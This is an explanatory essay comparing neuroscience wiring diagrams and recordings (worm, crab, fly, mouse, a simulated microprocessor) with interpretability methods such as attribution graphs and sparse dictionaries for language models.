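In the mouse, the recordings and the wiring come from the same animal, so researchers can compare them cell by cell. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* that biological neurons that respond to similar visual features are more likely to be connected than others whose branches come equally close. The rule also holds for cells in different layers and visual areas. But it describes an average tendency, so researchers can't use it to determine what a particular cell does from its connections.

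### One essential link among 31 synapses

The worm's connectome has been available for forty years, which makes it the best place to see the limits of a wiring diagram. Researchers used it almost immediately to study how the worm escapes from a touch. When something touches its tail, the worm speeds forward. The sensory cells that detect the touch, called PLM, have 31 synapses with 11 classes of cells. Researchers killed cells with a laser, watched what the worms could still do, and found that only one of those classes, PVC, was essential. PLM connects to PVC through just two chemical synapses and two gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts. For a touch on the head, the essential link is two synapses out of 58.

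The diagram was useful here because it showed the researchers which cells to test. But ranking the connections by their number of synapses would have picked out the wrong ones, and early guesses from the diagram about how information flows in the worm were mostly wrong. In 2024, Emmons wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome* that the functions of many of the worm's neurons were still unknown.

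One reason is that an image of a synapse doesn't show how strong it is. Researchers used a computer to connect two cells in a crab so that each inhibited the other, and the cells began to fire in turns. Changing the strength of these artificial synapses greatly changed the rhythm, as did changing one of the electrical currents within a cell, which no map of synapses would record. Conversely, in a simulation of five connected cells, three different changes to the connections had much the same effect on the rhythm of the middle cell, so a researcher could not work out from that rhythm alone what had changed.

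A wiring diagram shows which circuits are possible but not which one is running, because that also depends on neuromodulators. These are chemicals, such as dopamine, serotonin and small proteins called neuropeptides, that can spread well beyond the synapse and change how cells behave for seconds, minutes or hours. Researchers have studied their effects closely in a cluster of about 27 cells that controls a crab's stomach. The cells produce one rhythm for chewing food and another for filtering it, and some cells switch between the two. Depending on which neuromodulators are present, a synapse that is visible under the microscope may do nothing or may be important.

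The same wiring can even support opposite behaviours. In the worm, a sensory cell called ADL responds to a pheromone, a chemical signal from other worms. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the pheromone, while its gap junctions promote gathering with other worms. A neuropeptide receptor can suppress the gathering circuit at the cell where its inputs meet, without disabling the sensory cells' other connections. Someone with only the diagram would see both paths leading out of ADL but could not tell whether the worm would approach or retreat.

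### Signals that bypass the synapses

To find out how signals travel through the worm, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in its head one at a time while imaging the others' calcium levels, which rise when a neuron becomes active. Counting each direction separately, they measured 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of the 35,156 possible among the head's 188 neurons. For each measured pair, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* gives the strength and timing of the response and whether the effect was excitatory or inhibitory.

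The responses differed from what models based on the worm's anatomy predicted. The models might just have had the wrong synaptic strengths, so Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides. Some of the responses disappeared, which showed that cells had been signalling to each other outside the synapses, sometimes within a second and often where no direct connection exists. Besides slowly adjusting circuits, some neuropeptides carry fast signals between particular cells, much as synapses do, and an electron microscope can't show where those signals go.

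The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did. However, a response in the atlas does not always mean that two cells are directly connected, because the signal may have passed through several other cells on the way. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) compared groups of cells from the atlas with groups that became synchronised in a simulation based on the wiring, and found clear differences. One likely reason is that the simulation left out signals outside the synapses, but the two studies also covered somewhat different cells.

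### How many recordings does a connectome need?

If wiring alone isn't enough, researchers can add some recordings of activity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much this helps by using artificial networks whose properties they knew completely. A "teacher" network represented the brain, and a "student" network had the same connections but different properties for its cells and synapses, as if a researcher knew only the connectome. They then trained the student to imitate the teacher.

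Training the student on the teacher's task was often insufficient. The student learned to produce the right output while the activity inside it remained different. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A stimulus activates cells A and B by unknown amounts a and b. A excites a motor cell through 10 synapses and B inhibits it through 10, so that its activity is

10a − 10b

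Suppose the task requires this to equal 10. Then a = 2 and b = 1 works, but so does a = 5 and b = 4, so we can't tell how active either cell is even though we know the wiring and the behaviour exactly. But if we record A and find that a is 2, then b must be 1, so we learn the other cell's activity without recording it.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the same thing happens in larger networks. Recordings from a small subset of cells could remove the ambiguity, so the student also matched the teacher in cells it had not been trained on. Their theory can also help researchers choose which cells to record. The theory assumes that the connectome is accurate and that the model has the right kinds of unknowns. If a worm's cells communicate through neuropeptides that the model leaves out, recordings may not compensate for the missing connections.

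This is a good argument for mapping the wiring and recording the activity of the same animal. The mouse project did both for a small piece of cortex. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released Fish Fire&Wire, a preliminary dataset that does both for the whole brain of a larval zebrafish.

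## Where does the comparison with brain wiring hold, and where does it fail?

In their March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues made two comparisons with biology. They hypothesised that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of living things, and they likened tracing the connections between features to producing a wiring diagram of a brain. They warned against taking the first comparison too literally, because biologists know what a cell is, whereas the definition of a feature is still unclear and changes as the tools improve.

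That warning applies to the second comparison too, since a wiring diagram is only as well defined as the things it connects.

| | Connectome of a brain | Map of a language model's features |
|---|---|---|
| How do researchers find the units? | They see cells in electron microscope images and trace the branches | They train a dictionary on the model's activity and infer the features |
| Do they know the raw wiring? | Only in part, after years of imaging and correction | Yes, the model's file contains every weight |
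| What does an edge mean? | Two cells share a certain number of synapses, usually of unknown strength | One feature adds a calculated amount to another's input, in a stand-in for the model |
| Does the map hold for all inputs? | The anatomy does, but neuromodulators change which connections matter | An attribution graph holds for one prompt; virtual weights hold for all prompts but leave out attention |
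| How complete is it? | The fly maps have nearly every cell but less than half of the synapses | Error nodes stand for what the dictionary misses, and the graph doesn't explain attention |
| How hard is it to test by intervention? | Researchers need living animals, often genetically altered | Researchers change some numbers and run the model again |

### Cells without wiring, wiring without cells

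Neuroscientists mapping a brain know that its units are cells and have to find how they connect. A membrane surrounds each cell, so two teams looking at the same images may disagree about where a thin branch leads but rarely about whether a cell is there. Researchers can also match cells between animals, as Berg and colleagues did with their male fly.

Interpretability researchers have the opposite problem, because they know the wiring exactly but have to find the units. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed can share fewer than half of their features. A neuroscientist who traced the same tissue again would expect to find mostly the same cells.

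Features may have more in common with cell types than with cells. Neuroscientists have to decide how finely to divide cell types, and interpretability researchers make a similar decision about features when they choose a dictionary's size. But revising the cell types doesn't change the cells and synapses on the map, whereas switching to another dictionary can change every node and edge in an attribution graph.

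A model's neurons are a closer match for cells than dictionary features are, because the architecture defines them exactly. If Cammarata is right that most of these neurons have one main job, a graph of them would be more like a connectome than a graph of features is. The resemblance would still be loose, because a neuron in a model computes a weighted sum and a nonlinearity, whereas *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023) argues that single biological neurons compute and remember far more than standard network models assume.

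The two kinds of map also go wrong in different ways. If a tracing program joins two cells by mistake, someone can check the image and correct the error. A transcoder can add a shortcut that the original model doesn't contain, and there is no image of the true features to check it against. Missing synapses do less harm if they are spread evenly over a map, but a dictionary's omissions are uneven because it does worst on unusual text, such as the scrambled request for password-stealing code.

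Interpretability researchers have plenty of data. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares their position to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but points out that all these numbers are still not an explanation. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau says that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of a mouse's neurons, while researchers can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes, and that the difficulty is sifting through them.

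In both systems, the same fixed wiring supports different circuits at different times, which makes them more alike in this respect than the table suggests. The active circuit depends on neuromodulators in the crab's stomach and on attention patterns in a transformer. Researchers can read the attention patterns exactly, but an electron microscope image doesn't show which neuromodulators were present.

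### Which kind of connectivity does each map show?

The three kinds of connectivity that neuroscientists distinguish (structural, functional and effective) all have counterparts in a language model.

A model's weights and virtual weights are both structural, because they are there whether or not a text uses them. An anatomical map is useful partly because it rules out most direct connections. In the worm, only a few percent of the possible pairs of cells are directly connected. But a table of virtual weights rules out very little, because almost every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight. TWERA is partly structural and partly functional, because it also takes account of how active two features are together.

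An attribution graph is closest to effective connectivity for a single input to the model. Its edges have a size and a sign, and they depend on what is active. However, an edge measures how much of a feature's input came from the source, while effective connectivity concerns what happens when the source changes, and the two can differ. Suppose a feature switches on only if its input exceeds 3, and sources A and B each contribute 2. The feature's activity is then 4, and each edge is 2. If we remove A, the feature's input falls to 2 and it switches off, so its activity drops by 4, twice the size of A's edge.

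An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, with attention held fixed. By contrast, when a neuroscientist stimulates a cell in a living worm, the rest of the nervous system can respond. The counterpart of the worm's signalling atlas would be a large set of interventions in the original language model, and an attribution graph is a prediction of their results.

Bates and colleagues' estimate of influence in the fly is the same sort of prediction, and Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes of an attribution graph with nearly the same formula. The formula suits an attribution graph better. Signals in a brain can travel in loops, so the sum over all paths is finite only if the signals fade on the way. In an attribution graph they move only towards the output, so every path ends. The formula also assumes linear effects, which is a rough approximation for a fly's cells but holds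 between active features in the local replacement model, as long as none crosses its threshold. The calculation is therefore more exact for an attribution graph than for the fly, but it describes the replacement model, not the language model itself.

### Single cells or patterns across many cells

The comparison with a connectome assumes that neuroscientists explain behaviour by tracing connections between cells, but many of them doubt that this will work for thinking. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes two schools. On the Sherringtonian view, an explanation consists of particular cells and their connections. This view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by following signals from sensory cells to muscles. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield,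 treats the activity of a whole population of cells as a point in a space and explains thinking by how that point moves. On this view, the wiring helps explain the shape of the space but isn't the main explanation of thinking.

Researchers have used both the single-cell account and the population account to explain the same experiment. A monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift left or right, and then looks in the direction it thinks they are moving. According to the single-cell account, cells in one brain area detect motion and send signals to cells in another, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many individual cells in the second area show no such build-up. It appears when researchers combine the activity of many cells, as the population account would predict.

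Anthropic's method draws on both the Hopfieldian and Sherringtonian views of the brain. A dictionary feature is usually a pattern across many neurons, so finding one fits the Hopfieldian focus on populations of neurons. Researchers then treat the feature as a node and trace its connections, as Sherrington would have done with a cell. The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters fits the Hopfieldian view more fully, because researchers explain the counting by the curve's shape and how attention heads rotate it.

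The sparsity of dictionaries also has a precedent in neuroscience. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) quotes Horace Barlow's 1972 proposal that perceptions come from a few active neurons in a very large, mostly silent population. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this description, since only a tiny fraction of its features are active on any token. But this isn't evidence that Barlow's idea holds for the model itself, because researchers train dictionaries to be sparse.

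### Mixed selectivity

The brain's counterparts to polysemantic neurons are cells with mixed selectivity, whose activity depends on several aspects of a task at once, such as which picture an animal has seen and what it has to do next. In one study, monkeys saw two pictures in a row and later had either to recognise the sequence or to pick out the two pictures in order. Researchers recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex and estimated how many independent ways the population's activity could vary. This estimate was lower when the monkeys made mistakes, but the difference disappeared when the researchers left out the part of the activity that depended on combinations of conditions.

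A small example shows why such cells could be useful. Suppose a later cell should respond when exactly one of two conditions, a and b, is true, where each is 1 if true and 0 if false. One cell for a and one for b are not enough, because if either provides enough input to activate the later cell, both together provide even more. Adding a cell that is active only when both are true solves the problem. The later cell can then compute

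a + b − 2ab

which is 1 when exactly one condition is true and 0 otherwise.

A cell with this kind of mixed selectivity responds to several things because later cells depend on its response to their combination. In superposition, by contrast, the overlap is only a drawback of storing more features. The monkey experiment doesn't prove that losing mixed selectivity caused the mistakes, because the researchers only observed that the two occurred together.

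The lookup feature for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit is similar because it responds to a combination of digits that later features depend on. A dictionary can give this combination its own node and a clear label. Treating every mixed response as a jumble of simpler features may therefore split a unit that the computation depends on.

### A microprocessor as the test animal

Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) uses a thought experiment to explore whether researchers would understand a system if they had its complete wiring diagram, a recording of every unit and the freedom to change anything. A neuropsychologist studies computers that someone has hit with a hammer, and finds that all those with no picture have a damaged video card. This shows that the card is necessary for the picture, but it doesn't explain how a computer works.

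In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Others had already photographed the chip's surface and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

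They first disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games and 186 for only one. The transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game, but someone who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some were specific to Donkey Kong. Interpretability researchers made a similar mistake with the attention head they first labelled "answer selection".

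Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they give as examples directly controls it. Researchers usually label features by looking at the texts that activate them, which carries the same risk of mistaking a correlation for a causal role.

Other methods gave partly correct results. One was a statistical test of whether activity in one part of the chip helps predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results, but in Pitfall it didn't detect the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six overall patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing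 memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them doesn't reveal how the chip runs a program.

Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. They also learn how transistors form logic gates and gates form an adder. None of the methods uncovered this organisation. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not be enough, and that neuroscientists should test their methods on systems people already understand. They didn't dismiss wiring diagrams, because they needed one to simulate the chip.

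Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to the chip that researchers have to a language model, so their result is also a warning for interpretability. It doesn't show that attribution graphs must fail, because Jonas and Kording didn't test anything like them. They also acknowledged that a brain differs from a processor in many ways, and that their methods might have worked better if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

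### Starting from the behaviour

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), agreed that the methods had failed but blamed the starting point. The recordings covered ten seconds of each game with nobody playing, and the analysis tested no hypothesis about what the chip had to do. They argued that recording a complete game would not have helped either. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would study the game, including how objects move, how players score and what the joystick does, before asking how the chip achieves this.

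Barn owls can locate sounds in the dark. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a brain could do this by delaying the signal from one ear and detecting when it coincides with the signal from the other. Researchers later found largely this arrangement in owls, but gerbils locate sounds by a different method. Studying an animal's behaviour can therefore suggest what to look for, but researchers have to examine its brain to find out which method it uses.

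The rhyming experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku meet much of this demand. Lindsey and colleagues began with two possible ways to write a couplet, then looked for evidence that would distinguish between them. The addition study also benefited from a clear idea of what the task requires. It is harder to say in advance what steps a model must take to refuse a request or judge whether someone is lying.

Krakauer also doubts that a wiring diagram can explain every kind of behaviour. In an interview with Jim Rutt, *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, he points out that a few cells drawn on a whiteboard are enough to explain why a knee jerks when a doctor taps it, but he can't imagine a similar drawing explaining why someone understands the word "justice".

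Attribution graphs have one advantage here, because their nodes have labels, such as "Texas", that readers already understand. But a graph can seem to explain an answer just because its labels fit a plausible story. Krakauer describes a similar risk in the same interview, where he warns neuroscientists against describing brain activity in the language of the behaviour they want to explain. Swapping Texas for California is a useful safeguard because it tests whether the label predicts what the model will do.

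### Which systems make good tests?

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, accepted the need to test methods but thought trained networks would be a better choice than a microprocessor. Like brains, they combine many weighted inputs and spread their work over many units, yet researchers can observe and change everything in them. When an explanation of brain activity falls short, a neuroscientist can blame neuromodulators or an area that nobody recorded. That common excuse is not available with an artificial network, so the fault must lie with the methods or the ideas behind them.

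Studies of artificial networks have already challenged neuroscientists' long-held assumption that a cell's strong response to something shows that the cell is important for processing it. According to Lindsay, these studies found that this kind of selectivity mattered much less than expected and was sometimes associated with worse performance.

Jonas and Kording wanted to test methods on systems that people already understand. Lindsay prefers networks that nobody understands yet, because someone who knows the right answer may steer the analysis towards it. Researchers would then judge a method by whether its explanations correctly predict the results of new experiments. The two approaches catch different mistakes. Researchers could see that a cross-layer transcoder had skipped a step in the handmade XOR network only because they knew how the network worked. But success on a small, tidy network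 doesn't guarantee success on a large one, so researchers still need to test a method's predictions about real models.

### Borrowing methods in both directions

Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic finds the comparison with biology useful because it suggests how to study language models. He told an O'Reilly podcast that the models are almost grown rather than written like a program. Researchers therefore look at which parts become active and switch some off to see what changes, as they would with a mouse. Ablation corresponds to damaging part of a brain, and steering corresponds to stimulating it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that neuroscience has many more methods to offer. It also describes representation engineering, which studies and controls a network through its overall patterns of activity, in line with the population view.

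A method borrowed from another field can bring assumptions that don't fit language models. The motif analysis of attribution graphs, for example, came from the study of gene networks, which can contain loops. A forward pass runs in only one direction, but the random graphs used for comparison apparently weren't restricted to one-way flow.

Neuroscientists can also learn from work on language models. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, written by a neuroscientist, argues that the field's techniques have underappreciated potential for studying biological brains. Krakauer calls AI models a "new creature" for neuroscientists and psychologists to study. Sparse dictionaries are an obvious candidate for analysing brain recordings, but they need a lot of data. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion samples for their small model. Recording that many from an animal, at ten measurements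 a second, would take about 25 years.
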